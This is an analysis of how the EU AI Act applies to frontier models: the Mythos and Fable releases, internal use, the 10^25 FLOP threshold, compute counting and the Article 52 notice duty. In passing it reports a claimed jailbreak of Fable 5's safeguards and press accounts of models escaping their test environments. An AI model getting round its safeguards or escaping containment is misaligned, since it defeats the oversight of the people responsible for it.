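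Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who was involved in drafting the Act, told POLITICO that the Union was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. That may be right for April, but a restricted release does not by itself avoid the Act. The definition of placing on the market sets no minimum number of customers and includes free supply. According to the guidelines, a company also places a model on the market when it first supplies it to one business in the Union that will build on it. Whether the Act applied to Mythos therefore depends on whether any recipient used it in the Union in the course of Anthropic's commercial activity. Outsiders could not easily tell, because several of the American partners have large European operations.

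The Commission's public position was vaguer. In April, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters about an obligation to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. He based that obligation on the Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed voluntarily, so the remark is weak evidence that the Act itself imposes a duty before any European release. In May, Regnier acknowledged that the Commission had sought access to Mythos for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

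The law firm CMS thought in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research and testing if it needed to, and that Glasswing was probably not testing in real-world conditions. This seems generous to Anthropic. The partners were working on software that people use every day, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes many of the later participants as vendors whose code other organisations, including governments, rely on. The partners' work looks more like ordinary use of the model than a test of it, and if it was a test, it took place outside the laboratory.

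By June it had become much harder to argue that Mythos was not on the Union market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported about 200 participants, with the new ones in 15 countries. Supplying the model to one company in a member state would be enough to place it on the Union market. A day earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported that ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, would join the programme. ENISA had access to the newer Mythos 5 by September, three months after selected partners received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

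Treating access for an agency like ENISA as placing on the market would be unwise, because it would give companies a reason to refuse European authorities access. A public body's trial is also easier to describe as testing than as commercial supply, although ENISA was to join the same programme as the corporate partners.

The legal position of Anthropic's next release was simpler. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and goes only to trusted partners. The Commission treats versions that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so releasing Fable 5 in Europe would also bring Mythos 5 under the Act. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels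 think tank CEPS, reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to take both offline worldwide three days after Fable 5 appeared, citing a claimed jailbreak (a way round the safeguards). The Act defines placing a model on the market as *first* making it available, so withdrawing it later probably does not undo the placing.

### Models withheld from Europe

A company can stay out of the Act by refusing to supply Europe, but the guidelines require it to do so explicitly. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a Japanese firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain. The Commission then considers the model placed on the Union market and treats the American developer as the provider, even though the developer never offered anything in Europe. If the developer had excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", the Japanese firm would be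 the provider instead.

The exclusion protects the developer but works somewhat against the Act's purpose. The Japanese firm would have to explain to the AI Office how someone else trained the model, and it may not have the necessary information. The developer has that information but would have no obligation to the AI Office. It could also decide on the exclusion after training had ended, so the rule gives the AI Office no power over the developer during training.

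CMS considers a model that its developer has blocked in Europe but that somebody uses to hack software there. The attack might count as output used in the Union, since the malicious code runs on European machines. But Article 2(1)(c) covers the provider and deployer of the AI *system*, and the attack would not mean that the developer had placed its model on the Union market.

### Models that a company never releases

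The debate that Mills describes could end with companies keeping their best models in-house permanently. Under one proposal, they would sell specialised products for business, science or mathematics while keeping the underlying model inside the company. If those products reach European customers, the Act should still apply to the model. Under recital 97, a company places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and sells access to that system. The model is also essential to the service under the Commission's test. This is true even if customers don't know which model the product uses.

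A company that used the model only for research and to improve its own operations, and sold nothing made with it, would have a much better case that the Act does not apply. On the narrow reading, it never becomes the model's provider. The wide reading would not cover it either, because that reading depends on the developer intending to place the model on the Union market. The only remaining basis for applying the Act would be the uncertain rules on internal processes, unless a European office uses the model and Pistillo's argument succeeds. The laws of California and New York, by contrast, expressly mention internal use.

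Mills quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply to these concerns: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Whether the Act covers accidents with unreleased models is still an open question in Brussels, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which reports on models that escaped their test environments.

### What internal use adds while a run is in progress

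Even people who want the Act to cover internal use do not extend it to the large pre-training run. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's work, places experiments, pre-training and post-training outside the Act until the company deploys the model, internally or externally. Pistillo himself is more cautious about where the Article 2(8) exclusion ends.

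Internal use could make a difference mainly during post-training, when developers go on training a model while their staff already use an early version. If that use counts as placing the model on the market, the company has the full set of duties during all later training, as it would for a model already on sale. For Mythos Preview, the duties would have started at most six weeks earlier, on 24 February instead of 7 April. For GPT-4, had the Act applied, they could have started six months earlier. A company could in principle also use a checkpoint before pre-training had finished, and the same reasoning would then cover the rest of the run, but a half-trained model is seldom worth using for a service.

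The AI Office might also learn about a training run through the older model that helps with it. If the older model is already on sale in Europe, its provider has to assess its systemic risks, which may include its ability to automate AI research. Questions about how the provider uses that model would lead to questions about its successor. But the provider's duties would still concern the older model, and would not require it to change how it trained the new one.

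All of this assumes that the AI Office knows about the internal use. Kwon and Casper write that a regulator needs facts about a model's size and uses to show that it has jurisdiction, but often cannot demand those facts until it has done so. Customers, journalists and competitors notice a product on sale, whereas news of an internal model comes mostly from the company or from leaks. Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to see general safety policies and reports of serious incidents for internal models, but not the detailed reports that signatories to the Code of Practice submit when they place a model on the market. They otherwise accept Pistillo's reading, under which internal use would often count as placing the model on the market, and the detailed report would be due then.

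The Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security. Neither recital 97 nor the Commission's example of internal use would have required that delay.

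## The 10^25 FLOP threshold and how training compute is counted

Article 51 makes the size of a training run the main test of systemic risk, and a large run is easier to foresee than internal use. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions.

- It has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.
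- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to meet the first condition, high-impact capabilities, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest this when it notifies the Commission. In principle a model can also meet the condition through benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and other technical tools, but the Commission had not specified those tools when it wrote its guidelines in 2025. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note, the Commission then moved the criteria for systemic risk down its list for 2026. So for now the first condition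 depends almost entirely on the FLOP count, although, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out, only one of the Annex XIII criteria concerns compute.

The second condition allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes ESM3, a protein-design model whose training took about 10^24 FLOP. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission can consider, and peer-reviewed work presents ESM3 as a frontier model in its field. It is harder to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which it must be for Article 51 to apply. A protein-design model does not meet the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models, and the Commission's examples of models that are not general-purpose include ones that simulate weather or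 physical systems. ESM3 could qualify only as an exception, by competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks.

Under the presumption, a model has systemic-risk status as soon as its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission designates a model instead, the extra duties start only when it informs the provider of its decision. Some of the Annex XIII criteria for designation, such as benchmark results and the number of users, are of little help while a model is still in training.

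### What counts towards the total

Under Recital 111, the total includes the compute for every activity meant to make the model more capable before its deployment, so fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data count as well as pre-training. Based on this, the European Commission's guidelines set a general rule that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes any compute used to update the parameters directly.

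If a developer generates training data with another model and keeps the data private, the compute used to generate it counts too, including for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. When models are merged, their compute is added together. If a developer averages the parameters of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, both below the threshold, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds it.

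The Commission lets providers leave out:

- evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research and failed experiments, if only the staff learned from them
- the training of the teacher model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning
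- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- calculations that a chip repeats to save memory.

Most of these follow from the general rule, but the exclusion for public data is a practical concession, because a developer may be unable to tell synthetic text on the internet from other text. As an odd side effect, a developer could apparently lower its own count by publishing the synthetic data it had generated.

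### Two ways to estimate it

The Commission offers two methods in the annex to its guidelines. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, or the average share of that peak the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50 per cent utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

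The second method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, or word fragments. The factor of six arises because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission recommends the formula only for some dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so using the full parameter count would overestimate their training compute. The formula also leaves out the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the developer has to add.

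Providers can use any method to estimate training compute, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold, so the Commission asks developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute.

Outsiders have limited means of checking these figures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that providers report both estimates so that the AI Office can look for discrepancies. It also suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing compute rule has an independent technical means of verifying a reported figure or detecting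 an undeclared run.

### A frontier run crosses the line in days

Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 35 per cent utilisation. Together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate, the training run reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 286,000 seconds, or 3.3 days.

| Day of the run | Compute so far (FLOP) | Multiple of the threshold |
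|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 14 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 33 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 10 |
| 90 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 27 |

The result does not depend much on the assumptions. The run crosses the threshold after 3.9 days at 30 per cent utilisation and after 2.9 days at 40 per cent. The 30 per cent margin of error hardly matters for a run that will end at 27 times the threshold.

If a developer waited for its running total to reach 10^25 and then took the two weeks that the Act allows for notice, it would notify the Commission on day 17, when the total was about 5.2 × 10^25. Much of the run would remain, but the developer would have settled the design and the data long before, and would be paying for 100,000 chips during any discussion of changes. The developer can notify the Commission before training starts only if it estimates the compute in advance. An advance estimate also distinguishes a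 run that will stop at 1.1 × 10^25 from one that will continue for three months, whereas the running total on day 3.3 is the same for both.

A developer with 10,000 such chips would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold on day 33 of training. Its forecast may be less certain if the developer has not decided how long to train.

### How many models are above the threshold

The research group Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. The list ends in mid-2025, so the true number is now certainly higher. It includes models from the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of 30 per cent could put them below the threshold. The largest is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the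 threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25.

Many of these figures are rough because developers often do not publish training details. Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores where it had no better information. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one of them, Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the model over the threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

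Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the largest runs have kept to that pace since Grok-3 appeared in early 2025, they are now well above 10^27 FLOP, more than a hundred times the threshold. This is an extrapolation, and growth could have slowed if developers used more of their chips for other work.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

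### Has the Commission changed the number?

The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 and on the Commission's website in November. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. It would do so by delegated act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts itself and that the Parliament or the Council can block.

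Pressure to raise the threshold goes back at least to the summer of 2025. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The internal note of February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed itself, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

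Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. In their view, it works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and 10^25 now covers older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP if applied to Grok-3. But as training methods become more efficient, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a regulator that wanted to track a fixed level of danger would have to lower the threshold. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports a higher one, because it compares a model with the most advanced models of the day.

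Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would make little difference to the supervision of the largest training runs. The 100,000-chip run would still cross the threshold on day 33, and its developer would still know this before starting. The Commission would lose early notice of runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, such as GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 × 10^25. Judging by Kumar and Manning's forecast, it would also have to raise the threshold again before 2028 if it wanted to cover only 10 or 20 models.

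### Is compute a good proxy for capability?

According to *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, the thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. There is good evidence that compute predicts capability during pre-training. Across 231 language models cited by Erben and colleagues, runs that used more compute consistently predicted text better. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute the most suitable metric for a first filter, because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can check it. The paper also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and proposes using it to trigger further scrutiny.

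The link between compute and ability is weaker after pre-training. Erben and colleagues find that post-training can greatly improve a model's abilities with modest compute, and that total compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task. This matters for safety because the worry about a model is often one ability, such as hacking.

The most serious objection to the threshold is that it ignores computation used after a model's release, when the model may reason at length or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustration in which a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once needs only 10^24 in one that uses more computation to answer. The second model would be at a tenth of the threshold. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because developers usually teach models to reason at length through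 reinforcement learning, and that training counts. But the counting rules do not reflect how much computation a customer later uses on each question.

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects on legal grounds, arguing that the Act began as a technology-neutral law about the uses of AI and that thresholds based on a single measure depart from that approach.

In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable approach at present, because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate easily. The Commission wrote this about the 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models, but the reasoning applies equally to 10^25. It also promised to look for other criteria. When a provider contests the presumption that applies at the higher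 threshold, the Commission will consider benchmark results and how far the model exceeds the threshold.

That is a reasonable defence of compute as a first filter, and a stronger one when the aim is to learn about a model before training, since benchmarks require a trained model and user counts require a released product. But the two kinds of error have different consequences. When the threshold catches a model that is no longer advanced, the provider has to argue its case. When it misses an efficient model, the Commission can still designate that model later, but without the early warning that only the threshold, among the criteria, can provide.

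### Distillation and heavy post-training

Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on how its developer divides the work between models. Suppose a teacher model was trained with 10^26 FLOP and a smaller student with 5 × 10^24. The teacher's training compute does not count towards the student's total, but the compute used to generate private text for the student does. If the teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token, it needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. Generating one trillion tokens would bring the student's total to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold even if the student has gained much of the teacher's ability. Generating three trillion would bring it to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold.

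The Commission's broad definition of "the same model" may still cover a distilled student model whose own training compute is below the threshold, and the guidelines cite distillation as a reason for that breadth. If the student counts as a further stage of its teacher, it shares the teacher's systemic-risk status regardless of its own compute. If it had a large pre-training run of its own, it is probably a separate model. The Commission does not explain how these two rules fit together.

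Post-training can push a model over the threshold even if its developer correctly estimated that pre-training alone would stay below it. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20 per cent of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. At that share, a model that used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training would finish at about 1.06 × 10^25. It is less clear whether training after release counts, because recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment". But the Commission expects providers to monitor total compute throughout the model's lifecycle, and Article 51(2) supports this approach because it refers simply to the computation used for the model's training.

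Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but neither company would normally have to report the modified model. The first never trained a model above the threshold, and the second used only 22 per cent of the original compute, so it would not normally become a provider. The one-third rule is only indicative, however, and the Commission could depart from it if the modification had significantly changed the model's capabilities.

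## The duty to notify the Commission

The EU AI Act's duty to notify relies on a developer being able to work out the size of a large training run before it starts. Under Article 52, the provider of a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the relevant requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met".

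According to the European Commission's guidelines, only two events can currently trigger the duty. One is that a model's cumulative training compute exceeds, or will exceed, 10^25 FLOP. The other is that a company modifies somebody else's model with high-impact capabilities so heavily that it becomes the provider of the modified model. High test scores do not trigger the duty, so a developer that matches the best models using 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission until the Commission adds benchmarks to the criteria.

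### When the two weeks begin

The Commission wants developers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins. The developer should notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold, or if a lower estimate later rises above it. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that notice can therefore be due before the model is on the market, and that an earlier working paper did not cover the duty in detail.

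The Commission's test is somewhat stricter than the Act's. Article 52 requires notice after it "becomes known" that the model will meet the requirement. Under the guidelines, notice may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that this is "reasonably likely". A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP but expects to stop early if the results disappoint can foresee that it will probably cross the threshold, but does not know that it will. It could argue that it does not have to notify the Commission yet, and the wording of the article would support that argument.

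The guidelines do not specify how long before the run a developer should make its estimate. If it makes the estimate the day before training starts, the deadline falls on day 13, when the run on 100,000 chips described earlier would already have used about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If it makes the estimate when it reserves the chips, the Commission could learn of the run months before training. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act supports the earlier date, because it bases the duty on the allocation of computing resources in advance. But a company often reserves chips for its work in general and decides later how to divide them between models. Until then, it may not know the size of any single run.

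### What the notice contains

Article 52 requires "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". For the compute threshold, the Commission asks in particular for two things:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations.

A complete notice could be two sentences long, stating that the company expects to use 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP and that it estimated this with the hardware-based formula. The estimate does not need to be accurate to two significant figures, because the Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent. If a company reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the actual figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25.

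The Commission does not ask where the chips are, when the run will start or end, or when the company hopes to release the model. It also does not ask for safety test results or plans. The notice is not a request for permission, since the Act contains no standstill and training can continue while the notice is pending. The company's description of how it estimated training compute may reveal a little more. A company that counts chips and hours may disclose the size of its cluster, and one that uses the formula based on parameters and training data may disclose the size of the model. But it could describe either method without giving the numbers it used.

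The guidelines also don't tell a developer to raise its reported compute figure if training continues. A developer that reports 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and then trains for three more months has already notified the Commission, which asks for a second notice only if it previously agreed that the model should not count as having systemic risk.

A notice with so little information mainly identifies the company for the AI Office to contact, and it depends on that company's honesty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The organisations complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

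### Arguing that a model should not count

With its notice, a provider can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks even though it meets the requirement. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission wants arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

The most promising argument is that the model will not be among the most advanced. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability, so a run slightly above 10^25 FLOP becomes easier to defend as the leading companies train with more. Before training, a provider can only offer forecasts of benchmark results, for instance from scaling analyses that extrapolate from smaller models. Arguing that safeguards will make the model safe does not help. In the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards still presents the risk,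 and the provider can use the safeguards later to show that it has mitigated that risk.

The Commission "strongly" advises a provider that contests the classification to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, data processing, training techniques, expected use of tools and much else. It asks for far less from a provider that simply notifies. A company training one of the world's strongest models has little reason to contest the classification because it is unlikely to succeed, so the AI Office may receive the most information about the least important unfinished models.

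Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision, hear the provider and let it see the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue until the Commission decides. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it treats the provider as bound from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If it accepts them, the extra duties end on the day the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that the information it gave was wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

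### A provider that stays silent

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk without having been notified, it may designate the model as such. Under the guidelines, the extra duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, whereas a designation under Annex XIII is not backdated. The Commission may also fine a provider that should have notified it.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider has to wait at least another six months before asking again. Article 52(5) does not mention providers that failed to notify, so they would apparently have to challenge the designation in court.

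The Commission can find an unreported model after release by looking at its performance, but during training it depends mostly on people who know about the run. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a confidential tool through which people who work with model providers can report possible violations. An engineer could use it to report a run, but would first have to believe that the provider was committing a violation by not reporting an unfinished model.

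### Can a company that is still training owe notice?

The engineer might have doubts after reading Article 3. The argument that no one has to notify the Commission about a new model during its training depends on five premises.

1. Article 52(1) imposes the duty on "the relevant provider" of "a general-purpose AI model".
2. Under Article 3(3), a company is the provider of a model only if it develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market.
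3. A company that is still training a new model has not placed it on the market.
4. Article 3(63) keeps models used for development out of the category of general-purpose AI models until they reach the market.
5. Article 2(8) exempts development work before release from the whole regulation, including Article 52.

The definition of a provider, the definition of a general-purpose model and the exemption in Article 2(8) each independently lead to the conclusion that notice is not due during training, so anyone who argues that it is due has to answer all three.

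Several commentators accept most of these premises, though not always with Article 52 in mind. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, the professional association for privacy and AI governance, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, because models in development fall outside both its definition of a model and its scope. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, Zhang Ying reads the definitions of a model, a provider and placing on the market together and reaches much the same conclusion about the duties in Chapter V. Zhang considers this a flaw in the law and sees real room for interpretation over whether the duties cover testing before release.

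If the five premises settle the matter, a model first "meets" the requirement as a general-purpose AI model on the day of its release, and the two-week notice period starts that day. The Commission could then receive notice thirteen days after the public began using the model, even though the developer knew the relevant number before the training run. Legislators meant the duty to give early notice, so this result is strange, but it is not a contradiction.

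The words "will be met" are the main textual obstacle to this view, although they would still apply in some cases. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then plans a long course of reinforcement learning that it knows will bring the total above 10^25. The words would apply to this company because it is already a provider with a model on the market. But such cases must be rare among frontier models, which now pass the threshold within days of the start of pre-training.

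Recital 112 is better evidence of what the legislators had in mind. They wrote that "providers of general-purpose AI models" can know whether a model would meet the threshold "before the training is completed", so they were evidently thinking of the main training run of a new model. Their use of "provider" and "general-purpose AI model" for a company and a model at that stage suggests that they did not expect Article 3 to exclude either. Article 54, on appointing a representative before release, also suggests this.

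A lawyer defending the guidelines would also appeal to *effet utile*, the principle that courts should interpret EU law so that it has practical effect. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of part of the voluntary code for model providers, applies this principle alongside the usual methods of interpretation, which are based on wording, context and purpose. The purpose of Article 52 favours notice during training, but the wording is inconclusive because the definitions conflict with the phrase "will be met".

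The principle only helps a court choose between meanings that a text can bear, and the definitions in Article 3 are not especially ambiguous. A company could also argue that its interpretation leaves the provision some effect, because "will be met" would still apply in a few cases after release. It could add that Article 52 begins with a model that "meets" the condition and requires the notice to show that the requirement "has been met", which fits a finished event better than a forecast.

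Article 2(8), which excludes development work, may be the hardest obstacle for the Commission. The Commission's best answer is probably that the duty to notify does not regulate development, because a company can train any model in any way and only has to report a number. That distinction is fair, but the exclusion is broad, and a duty that a company owes only because it is training a model looks like a rule about training.

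Most of these provisions can be reconciled by treating the duty as conditional on release. While the company is training, nobody can say whether it will become a provider, and the Commission has nothing to enforce. Once the company releases the model, it is a provider, the model is a general-purpose AI model, and the company should have notified the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold. A company that waited for release would have missed its deadline by months. This reading gives "will be met" a substantial role without rewriting the definitions, and it resembles the position on training records described earlier. Its weakness is that, if Article 2(8) means what it appears to mean, the company would be punished for an omission that was lawful when it happened.

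The better view seems to be that a company training a model for the Union market should notify the Commission before release, but the case is closer than the guidelines' confident tone suggests. It is more doubtful that the Commission could enforce the duty during the training run. No court has yet had to decide the issue, and it might not matter much for the largest companies, since filing a notice is almost no burden for them and a dispute with the AI Office could delay a release.

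### Four training runs

Suppose a company has booked chips for a run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP and intends to sell the model in Europe. The Commission had this case in mind. The company should notify the Commission within two weeks of estimating the run's compute, and waiting would be imprudent even if its lawyers preferred the narrow reading. If it releases the model without having notified, it risks being found in breach under both the wide reading and the conditional one.

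A company that trains a model only for customers in America and Asia does not have to notify on any reading, because it never places the model on the Union market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". If the company later decides to supply the Union, Article 52, taken literally, starts the two weeks when the company learned about the compute, which may have been a year earlier. It would be unreasonable to hold a company to a deadline that expired before it had any connection with Europe, so the two weeks should presumably start when it decides to supply the Union. A developer could unexpectedly face the same problem if it licenses its model to a foreign firm without clearly excluding the Union, since the firm's European product may make the developer a provider.

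The duty to notify is harder to apply to a company that has not decided whether to place its model on the EU market. The instruction to estimate compute before the run does not mention the developer's intentions. The condition that a company be training "with a view to placing" the model on the market appears in the guidelines' passages on the transition in August 2025. If that condition applies generally, an undecided company can delay its notice until it decides, as it can the other duties on the wide reading. The AI Office might answer that a firm that has sold every previous model in Europe can be presumed to intend to sell the next one there too, and that would be persuasive for most frontier companies.

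A company that keeps its model in-house may still have to notify the Commission. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers that preceded the guidelines, excludes models with systemic risk from the exception for purely internal processes. On that view, a frontier model that the company builds into its own system and puts into service would count as placed on the market even if only staff used it. The 2025 guidelines do not repeat this restriction in their example of internal use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. To be safe, an undecided developer can notify the Commission and state that it does not accept that it is a provider.

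Finally, a company might notify the Commission, start training and give up halfway because the model is not improving as expected. If it stops at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the model never met the requirement and the notice was a forecast that turned out wrong. Article 52 provides no procedure for withdrawing the notice. If the company stops at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the model crossed the threshold, but it is not on the market and probably never will be.

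The readings differ if the company had not notified the Commission before abandoning the model. The company broke the law on the wide reading, at least if it meant to sell the model in Europe, but not on the conditional reading, because it never became a provider. The Commission would be unlikely to pursue a company over an abandoned model, but the example shows that the wide reading can make a company liable for failing to report a product that never existed.

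If the company uses the abandoned model's parameters as the starting point for another model, the guidelines count the compute spent on the abandoned model towards the new model's total. For example, if the company abandons a run at 6 × 10^24 FLOP and starts a new run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP from its last checkpoint, the new model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company would have to notify the Commission, although neither run was above the threshold by itself.

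### What is known of practice

The Commission has treated the duty as in force since August 2025, and it could take decisions on classification from the 2nd of that month. According to its AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, the duty applies when providers "know they are developing" one of the most advanced models. The same page says the AI Office has since received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, which it considers its preferred tool.

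The Commission has not disclosed how many notices it has received or whether any arrived before a training run began. No company appears to have announced sending one, and the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation or decision on a provider's arguments against classification. Some such decisions may have been made without being announced, since the Commission must protect business secrets and has no obvious reason to publicise a notice about an unreleased model.

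Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date. No official list seems to have appeared by early December 2026, sixteen months after that provision began to apply, and the July 2026 announcement on the start of enforcement does not mention one. Epoch AI, by contrast, identified 33 models that had probably crossed the threshold by mid-2025.

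There may be innocent reasons for the delay. Article 52(6) sets no date for the first list. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, so they may not have had to notify the Commission yet about many of the models on Epoch AI's list. But the later deadline doesn't explain the delay for newer models, which have been on sale for more than a year.

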